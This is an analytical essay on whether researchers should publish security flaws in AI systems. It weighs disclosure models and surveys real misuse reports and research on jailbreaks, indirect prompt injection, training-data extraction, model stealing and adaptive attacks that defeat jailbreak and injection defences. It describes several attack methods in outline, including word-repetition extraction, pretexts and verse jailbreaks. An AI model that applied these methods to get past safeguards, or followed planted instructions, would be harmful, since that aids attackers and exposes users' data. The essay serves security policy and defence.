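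Swire also explained why secrecy tends to be weaker in computing. A hidden trap on a military base works best against the first intruder, who may not get a second try. Someone attacking mass-market software can easily test it many times and learn from each failure. The same is true of public chatbots, since anyone can send thousands of messages to one. But the company running the chatbot can see those messages and close the account, whereas a person testing a downloaded program works unobserved. A flaw in a hosted model may therefore stay secret somewhat longer than one in downloaded software.

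Swire announced his article on the Full Disclosure mailing list in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), saying that both slogans were often wrong. Aitel (2004) replied that computers were fundamentally different from physical property, because you would notice if somebody stole your chair but might not know that somebody had hacked you. This makes Swire's model harder to use, because defenders who can't see attacks can't easily estimate how many attackers already know the flaw.

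Vendors also have a competitive reason to prefer secrecy. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the wish to prevent attacks from the wish to protect a company's market position. A vendor that asks a researcher to stay quiet may have either motive, so its request isn't strong evidence that silence protects users.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied a similar choice in counterterrorism. They distinguished general information, which people can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from information about a known weakness in a particular target.

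In one model of general information, a government and a terrorist group search for targets at the same time, and releasing information speeds up both searches. The government usually benefits if it and the wider public are much better than the terrorists at using the information. For example, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade American border checks by degrading their fingerprints. They also found that scanning more fingers when the prints were poor fixed the problem, even against people who knew about the remedy. The border programme's managers hadn't thought of the weakness, so they hadn't known to consult anyone about it.

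For a known target, Shapiro and Siegel recommend publication when attackers probably know the weakness already and publicity would greatly improve the defence. They think the government should keep quiet when attackers probably don't know and the defence would hardly improve. They think the case for openness is strongest when a private owner would otherwise spend too little on protection. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left some weapons out of its security standard for power plants because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. Public exposure can pressure owners in such cases, much as a disclosure deadline pressures a software vendor.

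Sharing information with selected people is hard because officials must know which experts to ask and what those experts need. Shapiro and Siegel thought officials were more likely to know this when the information concerned a specific target. The same is true of AI. A researcher who finds a flaw in one company's chatbot knows whom to tell. If the finding is a new way of attacking language models in general, the best idea for a defence may come from somebody the researcher has never heard of.

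Fear of blame can also distort these decisions. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness that terrorists then attacked. An official who keeps a weakness secret is probably less likely to be blamed, even if nobody fixed it because it was secret.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the speed of repair. Suppose 20 attackers know about a flaw and each does one unit of harm a month. If nobody publishes the flaw, the vendor takes 12 months to fix it, so the total harm is 20 × 12 = 240 units.

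After publication, another 200 attackers know about the flaw, bringing the total to 220. If publication also leads the vendor to fix the flaw within a week, or about 0.25 months, the result is 220 × 0.25 = 55 attacker-months. If the fix still takes 12 months, the result is 220 × 12 = 2,640 attacker-months.

To find the break-even point, let t be the number of months between publication and the fix. Publication and silence do equal harm when

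220 × t = 240

which gives t ≈ 1.1 months, or about 33 days. Publication multiplies the number of attackers by 11, so it has to bring the fix 11 times sooner just to break even.

The break-even time depends heavily on how many attackers already know about the flaw. If 200 knew at the start and publication still added another 200, it would be six months. Rediscovery also makes silence more harmful. If five more attackers found the flaw each month, at a steady rate, the harm over a silent year would rise from 240 to 600 units. The break-even time would then be about 2.7 months, assuming that the 220 attackers who know after publication include all those who would have found the flaw anyway.

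A private report changes the calculation because the vendor can start work before the 200 newcomers know about the flaw.

| What the researcher and vendor do | Harm |
|---|---|
| The researcher tells nobody; the vendor fixes the flaw after 12 months | 240 |
| The researcher publishes at once; the fix takes a week | 55 |
| The researcher publishes at once; the fix takes 12 months | 2,640 |
| The researcher reports privately; the vendor fixes the flaw in one month; the researcher then publishes | 20 |
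| The vendor ignores a private report for three months; the researcher publishes; the fix takes a week | 115 |

Immediate publication with a one-week fix causes 55 units of harm, while a private report causes 20 units for each month the vendor takes to fix the flaw. The private report therefore does less harm if the vendor finishes within 2.75 months. If the vendor will act only after publication, a short deadline is better. Publishing after one month instead of three would reduce the harm from 115 units to 75.

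But a short deadline can backfire if the vendor is working as fast as it can. Suppose it needs two months. With a three-month deadline, the harm is 40 units. With a one-month deadline, only the 20 original attackers can use the flaw in the first month, but all 220 can use it in the second, so the harm is 240 units, the same as if the researcher had never told anyone.

The deadline does the most damage when no fix is possible within the year. If researchers publish after three months, the harm is then 60 units before publication and 1,980 afterwards, or 2,040 in total. Before copying a deadline from software, researchers therefore need to ask whether anyone can fix the AI flaw.

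The calculation assumes that every attacker is equally harmful and that a fix protects everyone immediately. Less skilled newcomers would do less damage, which favours publication. Slow updates would favour attackers even after a patch is released. Real decisions also require estimating how many people would use a published attack, which is much harder than it appears here.

### Does openness protect less in AI?

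Shevlane and Dafoe base their conclusion mainly on how hard it is to repair the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits. AI can imitate things people normally do, so these weaknesses are often ordinary social habits. In their main example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Researchers could warn the public about fake voices and text, but people who follow the warning may also stop believing true information.

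Detecting artificial voices may not solve the problem either. It could mean monitoring private calls, and a detector would sometimes flag real people. Attackers could also train their systems to evade the detector.

This argument is persuasive for fake voices and fake news, but security research on AI products is often about flaws that a company may be able to fix, such as a chatbot leaking a document or ignoring its restrictions. Shevlane and Dafoe left unsafe defects out of their main analysis. In an appendix on unintended harms, they say that a key solution to such harms is to fix the technology itself, possibly before publication. Their general conclusion therefore can't settle whether researchers should publish flaws in AI products.

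Researchers also can't assume that AI products behave like the software in Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, where a patch often takes only weeks and fully removes the flaw. The defences that Hong and colleagues tested sometimes made models worse at ordinary work. The three cases below apply Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to situations they didn't discuss, so the results are inferences.

### A flaw in a hosted service

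Someone might find that a prompt injection in an email can make an AI assistant forward its user's private documents. Attackers could easily test this with their own accounts, so others may discover it too. Copying the wording once it is public takes little skill, so publishing it before a fix would help the many attackers who could use the injection but not find it themselves.

Defence is also unusually effective here, because a repair to a hosted service protects every user at once. The company running the service may not know how to stop the model following planted instructions, but it can write ordinary code that requires the user's approval before any document leaves the account. This makes the product less convenient, and some users will approve requests without reading them.

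Here the researcher should get most of the benefit from a private report. Publishing after the repair adds few successful attacks on that service and warns other companies with a similar design. Reporting privately and then publishing can protect people at least as well as it does in ordinary software. But if the company refuses to treat the behaviour as a flaw, the researcher faces the same choice as with a software vendor that ignores a report, and publication may be the only way to press the company to act.

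### A jailbreak that works on several models

A jailbreak that works across models affects more than one vendor. Using it may only require typing a sentence, so people with no technical skill may be able to use a published prompt. The weakness may also come from how all these models learn. In that case, a company that blocks the published wording may not stop variations on it.

A researcher can report a jailbreak privately to every affected company, but telling more companies raises the chance of a leak. The companies will also finish fixing it at different times. Shapiro and Siegel point out that protecting one target may send attackers to another, and switching is easy with jailbreaks because someone who wants a forbidden answer usually doesn't care which model gives it.

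The slowest company to fix a flaw largely determines whether early publication was a mistake. Suppose the 220 attackers in the worked example, whose figures are invented, are spread evenly over ten services. Nine services fix the jailbreak within a week, and the last takes a year. If the attackers stay where they are, they do about 314 units of harm, compared with 240 without publication. If those on the nine repaired services all move to the last one, the total is 2,640, the same as if no company had fixed anything.

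The flaw in the email assistant is different, because an attacker who wants a particular company's documents can't get them by switching to an assistant that the company doesn't use. Individual repairs give much less protection against a jailbreak, so Shevlane and Dafoe's caution seems more justified there.

There is still a case for publishing a general description of how such a jailbreak works. Companies can test whether their models share the weakness, and outside researchers can look for a defence that covers variations. Those benefits don't all require a collection of working prompts. Publishing the prompts before every company has responded mainly helps people who couldn't have written them.

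### An attack on open weights

With an open-weight model, whether a published finding favours attackers or defenders depends largely on who is running the copy. If researchers publish a cheaper way to retrain such a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, an attacker can use the method on a private computer, where the developer can't see or stop the attempt. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so defenders, much like the owners of master-key locks, have no easy way to fix what is already in use.

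Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is strongest here. Publication can still help a developer decide whether to release the next model's weights, or show regulators that built-in refusals offer limited protection. Developers and regulators need a credible result, and perhaps a private demonstration, more than a finished retraining tool. The tool would be most useful to attackers who couldn't build it from the description.

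The authors might answer that people already know how to remove refusals and that one more method makes little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe would rule out that defence, because every author in the field could use it. Their rule seems too strict when the new paper merely confirms what attackers can already do, since withholding it doesn't remove the earlier papers. The rule is more convincing when the new method makes the attack much cheaper or puts it within reach of less skilled people.

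The position is different when a potential victim runs the copy. A business might use a downloaded model in a customer service chatbot and be vulnerable to planted instructions. The business can replace the model, filter incoming text or limit what the chatbot can do. The developer can't impose any of these changes and may not know the business exists, so a private report to the developer won't necessarily reach the people who have to act.

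Swire expected disclosure to help defenders most when there are many independent users, no way to contact only the friendly ones, and no authority that can order them to adopt a defence. A public warning will also reach attackers, but without it many businesses running the model would have no reason to change anything.

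## What attackers take from published research

A published jailbreak does harm only if an attacker notices it, gets it working and uses it on a live product. Researchers have measured the second step in some detail. Most of the evidence on the other two steps comes from companies' reports on attackers they caught, and these reports rarely show where an attacker learned a method.

### Noticing a method

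Published attacks are easy to find. JailbreakDB, a collection of jailbreak prompts by Hong and colleagues, is free to download from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They built it by cleaning and expanding smaller collections, and recorded where the prompts came from. They also released 166,200 records of how models answered harmful requests, with the settings and the judges' verdicts. Other researchers can use these records to check a result, but an attacker could use them to find the methods that worked best on a particular model.

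Newspapers spread the simpler ideas to people who don't read research. A New York Times article from May 2026, which the Spokesman-Review ran as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, describes how researchers in Italy got past the protections of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in verse, an idea that readers can understand without technical training.

None of this shows how many attackers read published research. Download figures wouldn't help much, because they don't distinguish criminals from students and developers.

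There is better evidence that attackers collect public material about flaws in ordinary software. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers had experimented with an add-on for Claude that draws on more than 85,000 flaw reports, dated 2010 to 2016, from WooYun, a Chinese bug bounty platform. A North Korean group called APT45 sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly catalogued flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. The report doesn't show these attackers using papers on jailbreaks in the same way.

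### From paper to running code

Engineers used to turn jailbreak papers into programs themselves, working through each paper, filling in missing details and checking the results. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents. They wanted to keep safety tests up to date, because engineers were taking weeks or months after publication to add new attacks to the tests.

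Their system divides the work between three agents. A planner reads the paper and writes a specification that includes the steps of the attack, its default settings and any prompt templates, copied word for word. A coder writes the program and tests it until it runs. An auditor then compares the code with the specification line by line and returns it to the coder if anything is missing or different. If the paper has official code, the agents use it to settle details the text leaves open.

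The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the paper and compares the success rates. If the new version's rate is more than ten percentage points lower, another agent gets one attempt to find and fix the problem.

The agents turned 30 published attacks into running code in an average of 28.2 minutes each. The quickest took three minutes and the slowest 96. Eight of the attacks had no usable official code, so the agents built those from the text alone.

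The new versions' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. The higher and lower results largely cancelled out, so the new versions' average success rate was only 0.26 points higher than the published average, which makes them look more exact than they were.

For the eight attacks without official code, the published success rate averaged 90.0% and the agents' versions averaged 85.6%, based on the individual results that Fang and colleagues report. For the 22 attacks with official code, the agents' versions scored about two points above the published rates. The missing code therefore seems to have made only a small difference, but attacks published without code may also be simpler and thus easier to rebuild.

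Fang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rebuilding five attacks twice, once from the paper's text alone and once with the official code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the original papers had reported 77.0%. The code added about five percentage points to an attack that was little more than a prompt template, but nearly 49 to a complicated one that takes several turns of conversation.

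Withholding code does little to stop attackers when the method is simple. It helps more when the method depends on many small programming choices, but even then it may not be enough, because an attacker doesn't need to match the published success rate. A method that works on half of all requests may be good enough for someone with one request and several methods to try.

A paper can also reveal the most important part of an attack without including any code. If its appendix contains the complete prompt templates, an attacker can copy them. For simple attacks, withholding the prompts, as some authors do, probably matters more than withholding the code.

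Jailbreak Foundry, whose code is public, also brings more people into the Goldilocks zone, where attackers can use a finding they couldn't have made. Someone who can run an AI agent may no longer need to program the attack. But the choice of model still matters. The standard version used hosted models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and these companies could try to refuse such work. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner with Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, the success rate of the most complicated of three test attacks fell from 100% to 46%, while that of the simplest hardly changed. Removing the planner altogether reduced the complicated attack's success rate only to 94%, so for that attack, having no planner worked better than using Kimi-K2.5.

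The experiment has several limits. It included only papers that used one of two standard sets of harmful requests, and excluded attacks that involve images or require access to a model's internals. Fang and colleagues compared one result per paper, nearly always from an attack on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. The agents also had official code for most of the attacks.

In a second test, the attacks' success depended heavily on the target model. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on the same ten models, with the same requests and judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but 29.5% on GPT-5.1, a newer model from 2025. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average was 9.1%, and half the attacks never worked.

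Although average success rates were low, one attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, and another on 82% of those to GPT-OSS-120B. If agents can rebuild 30 attacks cheaply, an attacker can try them all and keep the one that works. On a live product, the attacker would still face risks the test didn't measure, such as the company noticing the requests and closing the account.

### What attackers use on live models

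The attackers in Google's reports mostly relied on a simpler method, lying about who they were to get help from Google's Gemini model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes such cases, and iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* recounts several of them. Google's May 2026 report adds more cases, and IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* covers a later one.

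| Case | What the attackers did | Type of method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group linked to China | Claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition | Pretext | iTnews |
| MUDDYCOAST, an Iranian group | Claimed to be students working on projects and papers | Pretext | iTnews |
| UNC2814 | Told Gemini to act as a security expert | Pretext | Google |
| PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program | Gave Gemini a harmless role in a built-in prompt | Pretext | Google |
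| UNC6201 and UNC5673, both linked to China | Used public tools to register or pool accounts | Account abuse | Google |
| A group linked to China | Ran open-weight models in its victims' cloud systems | Open weights | IT-Administrator |
| DUSTMAKER, a malicious program | Planted instructions for AI coding assistants | Prompt injection | IT-Administrator |

The group that claimed to be in a competition learned by trial and error. After the story worked, it prefaced later requests about phishing and breaking into systems with a similar explanation. Google called the expert role in UNC2814's prompts a simple form of prompt injection, using the term more broadly than usual. Google also reported in May 2026 that attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of the most advanced models.

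A cover story is easy to invent and hard to block without turning away honest users. The New York Times article describes how the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing the network's defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the method still worked weeks later. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks. An attacker who can get help this way has little reason to study a 20-page paper.

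Attackers who get past a model's refusals can still lose their accounts if the company notices the misuse, so they put a lot of effort into getting more. UNC6201 tried to use a script from GitHub that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. UNC5673 used public software to pool several accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI so that its members could share the cost.

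Other attackers steal access to AI models. IT-Administrator describes an attack system that managed more than 23,800 stolen credentials, including keys to AI services. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's November 2026 report describes a trade in unauthorised access to powerful models, known as "LLMjacking".

Sellers also offer access to models they have jailbroken. In February 2026, Google described Xanthorox, a service whose operators claimed to have their own AI model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers of such a service don't need to read research or know how the jailbreak works. In its description, Google doesn't say where the operators got their method.

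Attackers can also get around refusals by using open-weight models. A tool called Heretic removes a model's trained refusals with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that a year earlier this had been very complicated, but "now you can just do it from your phone." The Times article doesn't name any attacker who has used Heretic.

In a much larger case of misuse, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model, Claude, to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The New York Times reports that Anthropic discovered this by monitoring activity on its systems, but doesn't describe how the hackers got Claude to cooperate.

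Most of these cases come from Google, which sees misuse of Gemini and breaches that its security firm Mandiant investigates. Attackers who prefer other models may behave differently. Still, pretexts and extra accounts appear repeatedly in reports covering more than a year, and Google did not trace a jailbreak to a particular paper in any of these cases.

### How long prompt injection took to spread

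Prompt injection gives a rough idea of how long attackers take to adopt a new kind of attack. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the attack against applications built on language models. They called it *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never enters prompts into the model directly.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common the attack had become. They searched for 3,963 telltale phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then excluded matches in articles and tutorials that only discussed the attack. The remaining instructions appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

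The websites' own operators planted about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl, and many seem to have wanted to keep AI programs from copying their pages. The largest group, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt those programs, usually by making them produce garbage such as random numbers. There were also 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work and 1,521 meant to promote something, such as a product or a job applicant. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets. Some instructions fit more than one category.

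Instructions planted in web pages didn't work very often when Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised the pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. An assistant that can send emails or run commands might behave differently, and following a planted instruction even once could do much more damage than a bad summary.

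Google searched several versions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the starting number may have been very small. Google found a few attempts to steal data, but hardly any used the advanced prompts that researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers hadn't yet used this research on a large scale. Many of the other instructions looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners.

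Both searches used known phrases, so they would have missed attackers who chose unusual wording. They also covered only some of the places where an attacker might plant instructions. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and can't include private emails or company documents, so neither count would include a thief who targets one company's assistant by email.

These measurements show that hostile instructions were on the public web by October 2025, more than two years after Greshake's paper. Some may have been there much earlier, so the actual delay may have been shorter. The clearest malicious case is DUSTMAKER, which IT-Administrator reported about three years after the paper. The program hides instructions in folders that AI coding assistants use and gets the assistants to run commands in the background.

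Attackers respond much faster to ordinary software flaws. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a summary of its November 2026 report, describes attackers whose AI systems continuously scan software updates and build attacks on the flaws those updates fixed. Hindustan Times adds that the systems can also test the attacks and that people don't need to direct each step.

Google's plausible explanation for the slower start of prompt injection is that attackers used to consider it exotic and difficult, and that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even when manipulated. Attackers also gain little from manipulating a chatbot that only summarises web pages, but more from a coding assistant, which can run programs on its user's computer. If attackers were mostly waiting for worthwhile targets, they probably won't wait another three years to use a newly published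 attack on today's assistants.

### Do real attackers need research?

Some researchers have long doubted that attackers pay much attention to academic work on AI. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), just as ChatGPT was setting off the AI boom. Researchers use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect a model's output, to search for inputs that will fool the model. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that this is why companies' security staff had not prioritised defences against the more elaborate attacks. Their evidence was three real-world cases and a review of recent papers from the leading security conferences.

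Lists of real attacks can be misleading too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and finds that some supposedly real-world examples were carried out by academics, sometimes against working products, but without any malicious purpose. These cases proved that an attack was possible without showing that any criminal would want to use it.

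The argument still has support in some areas. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a system that looks for intruders on computer networks. This isn't surprising, because outsiders normally can't examine such a system's internal calculations or send it practice queries.

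Google's reports on chatbots also mostly fit the sceptical view. Attackers claimed to be students, registered more accounts or bought access from someone else. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, told reporters in November 2026 that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

Simple tricks and research methods differ much less for language models than for the systems that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. An attacker can claim to be a student without computing a gradient, yet Hong and colleagues' catalogue of jailbreak methods includes hiding a harmful purpose behind an academic explanation. Google's list of techniques also classifies the expert roles that attackers invented as "LLM Jailbreak". Attackers' use of simple methods is therefore not evidence that those methods are missing from the research.

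Ready-made tools weaken the argument further, because an attacker who would never calculate a gradient may still run a program that does. Heretic relies on complex mathematics that its users don't need to understand. Jailbreak Foundry may also reduce the skill needed for text-based jailbreaks, since its agents handle most of the reading and programming.

Model extraction now also happens outside the laboratory. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) reports that Google had seen an increase in attempts to copy its models through ordinary access. Simple pretexts can't replace extraction, because the attacker wants to reproduce the model, not just obtain one forbidden answer.

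Attackers exploit software updates quickly, which suggests that they will use published findings when the reward is clear. An unpatched flaw may give them direct access to a computer, whereas a jailbreak only gives them a model's help, which they might also get with a cover story or an open-weight model. If AI companies manage to close these easier routes, sophisticated jailbreaks could become more attractive. The sceptical case describes what attackers have needed so far, so it could then become less accurate.

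### Why methods are hard to trace

Even when a company catches an attacker using a known jailbreak, it may have no way to tell where the attacker found it. Someone might post a prompt on a forum, a researcher might then collect, test and name it in a paper, and an attacker might copy it from either place. The attacker could also have invented it independently, which is plausible for something as simple as a cover story.

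According to the New York Times article, people who discover a new jailbreak sometimes keep it to themselves so that AI companies won't block it. If researchers later publish the same method, people who use it may appear to have learned it from the paper, even if they had known it for months.

The attackers who get caught are also not a representative sample. MUDDYCOAST asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the group's server addresses and encryption keys, which helped Google disrupt its operation. A more careful attacker whose jailbreak made its requests look harmless would be less likely to appear in a report. Crude methods are therefore probably less common among all attackers than among the known cases, although nobody can say by how much. Google doesn't disclose the technical details of how it monitors Gemini, so outsiders can't estimate how many attackers it misses.

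When someone misuses a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer has nothing to examine. Services that pool accounts mix the traffic of many users, which makes each user harder to follow.

AI companies could still learn more by searching their records of past conversations for distinctive wording from published jailbreaks and comparing how often it appeared before and after each paper came out. Google's May 2026 report contains no such comparison for jailbreaks. Khodayari and colleagues have shown that copied wording can be measured. When they grouped the planted instructions they found on the web by shared words, 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

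Researchers and curious readers also try out new jailbreaks, so a sudden increase in a jailbreak's use after publication wouldn't all be malicious. To tell the difference, a company would have to look at what people asked for and what else they did with their accounts. Even if it found a criminal using an exact copy of a published prompt, it couldn't tell whether the crime depended on the paper, because the same person might have got the answer by claiming to be a student.

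## What defenders gain from published attacks

Defenders use published attacks to repair particular flaws, test their defences, train models and check companies' claims. These uses are relatively easy to trace because researchers cite the attacks they use and outsiders can see when a product changes. The evidence is strongest for testing and weakest for training.

### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this text an outsider could recover without having seen it first. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or fragments of words) matched existing text exactly.

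In models with public training data, such passages made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, looked much safer. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. Only 0.02% of the output matched. They suspected that training the model to act as a helpful assistant had suppressed the leaks.

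ChatGPT still contained text memorised from its training data. When the researchers asked it to repeat a single word endlessly, it sometimes drifted into other text, some of it copied directly from that data. Memorised text appeared about 150 times more often than in normal use. For $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, about 17% contained some that the model had memorised.

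The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day embargo. Other people had noticed the same odd behaviour in early August and posted about it, without realising that the text came from training data. The embargo therefore withheld the explanation for a trick that was already public.

OpenAI's service soon stopped leaking text this way, according to SecurityWeek. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* describes a warning that such requests broke ChatGPT's rules. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* covers later versions of the attack and OpenAI's filtering of repeated tokens.

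Microsoft also hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a journalist tried the attack on both companies' versions for The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Microsoft's version still produced random text after repeating the word, though the journalist couldn't confirm that any of it was training data. OpenAI's version only kept repeating the word.

The private report probably did more than publication to get OpenAI to repair its service, since OpenAI had 90 days to act before the paper appeared. Publication let other people check copies that OpenAI didn't run. It also warned developers that a model could pass a privacy test and still contain a lot of memorised text.

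The researchers' post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes blocking one exploit from fixing the underlying weakness, which it describes as "much harder to understand and to patch". A filter can stop requests for endless repetition, but the model still contains the memorised passages, and a different kind of request might extract them.

The strange behaviour was still possible in at least one hosted model two years later. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that a prompt could make Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drift into arbitrary text, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. That experiment did not include an attempt to recover training data. On an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 44% of 3,750 outputs drifted, but only 0.35% of the tokens after that point were verbatim training data, so an attacker would have to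 pay for a lot of useless text. OpenAI's repair therefore seems to have held against the original attack, but memorisation remains a problem.

Nasr and colleagues also notified the developers of the open-weight models they had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. Copies that people had already downloaded would still contain the memorised passages.

### Part of a model for under $20

Companies can sometimes fix a flaw without changing the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes one such flaw in the APIs for OpenAI and Google models.

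A language model finishes its calculations with a list of *h* internal numbers. Its last layer turns these into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. If W is the table of weights in the last layer and g is the list of internal numbers for one prompt, the list of scores is

s = W × g

Suppose h is 2. Every list of scores, however long, is then a mixture of the same two columns of W. Two lists from different prompts are usually enough to reconstruct any other, so a third adds no new information. An outsider can find h for a real model by collecting lists until new ones stop adding information and counting how many were needed to reach that point. For Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model, this method gave 2,047, one less than the correct answer. The outsider can also recover W from the same lists, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

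The companies' interfaces didn't display the full list of scores, but optional settings returned enough information for the researchers to reconstruct it. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two small models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, h, for up to $200 and $800 respectively. They estimated that recovering the layer from the cheaper version would cost about $2,000, but didn't try. OpenAI confirmed that their value of h was correct and asked them not to publish it. The researchers deleted the data they had taken.

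Before the paper came out, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several changes, each with a drawback for customers. For example, removing the setting that makes chosen words more or less likely would stop the attack, but some customers use that setting to control a model's output. Letting customers use either that setting or the one that displays probabilities, but not both at once, would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

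These changes didn't remove the property that the attack relies on, which every model with this kind of last layer has. Protection therefore depends on the interface revealing too little for the attack to work. Carlini and colleagues warned that hiding the scores completely might be difficult in the long run. However, they saw no immediate practical use for the extracted layer and no obvious way to extract another.

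Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same flaw independently at about the same time, so withholding the paper would probably not have kept the flaw secret for long. Carlini and colleagues had sent advance copies of the paper to every company they thought might be affected. Publication was probably most useful to companies they couldn't have contacted, such as those that hadn't yet designed an interface.

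### A method for finding new jailbreaks

Models are harder to repair when researchers publish a method that can generate many attacks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search on open-weight models to find strings of text that made a model more likely to comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models.

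A company can easily block a string it has seen, but anyone with a suitable open-weight model can then rerun the search for a new one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, say that some companies soon updated their models to resist these attacks, but that outsiders can't tell whether the models became more robust or the companies merely put a safeguard, such as a filter, in front of them.

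The method still works on some models that have no extra defences. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten types of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Strings of this kind had the highest success rate, at 62%. The result doesn't show how well they would work against a current hosted model with several layers of protection.

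Defenders gained little from the individual attack strings, which were easy to block but also easy to replace. The search method was more useful because defenders could run it against their own models to produce new attacks.

### Why a defence must face attackers who know it

A defence can look almost perfect against a fixed list of attacks because its developers may have designed it around the same or very similar prompts. The list also stays the same when an attack fails, whereas a real attacker can try something else. Security researchers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. An attack designed for a particular defence is called *adaptive*.

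Even researchers who try to test their defences this way can miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences meant to stop attackers from using tiny changes in input to fool programs that recognise images and other data. They broke all 13, although every one had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences and nearly all had been through some adaptive testing by their developers.

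Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, looked for parts that might fail, and built an attack around those parts. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that broke somebody else's defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

This work was possible because the code for all 13 defences was public or available on request. Tramèr and colleagues told the developers about the attacks before submitting their paper, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked. The team then published its own code, along with an account of how it found each attack. Earlier papers had usually presented only the successful attack, so readers didn't learn how to find others.

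Five years later, research on language models had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, including 2% for MetaSecAlign on a standard set of fixed attacks.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
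|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
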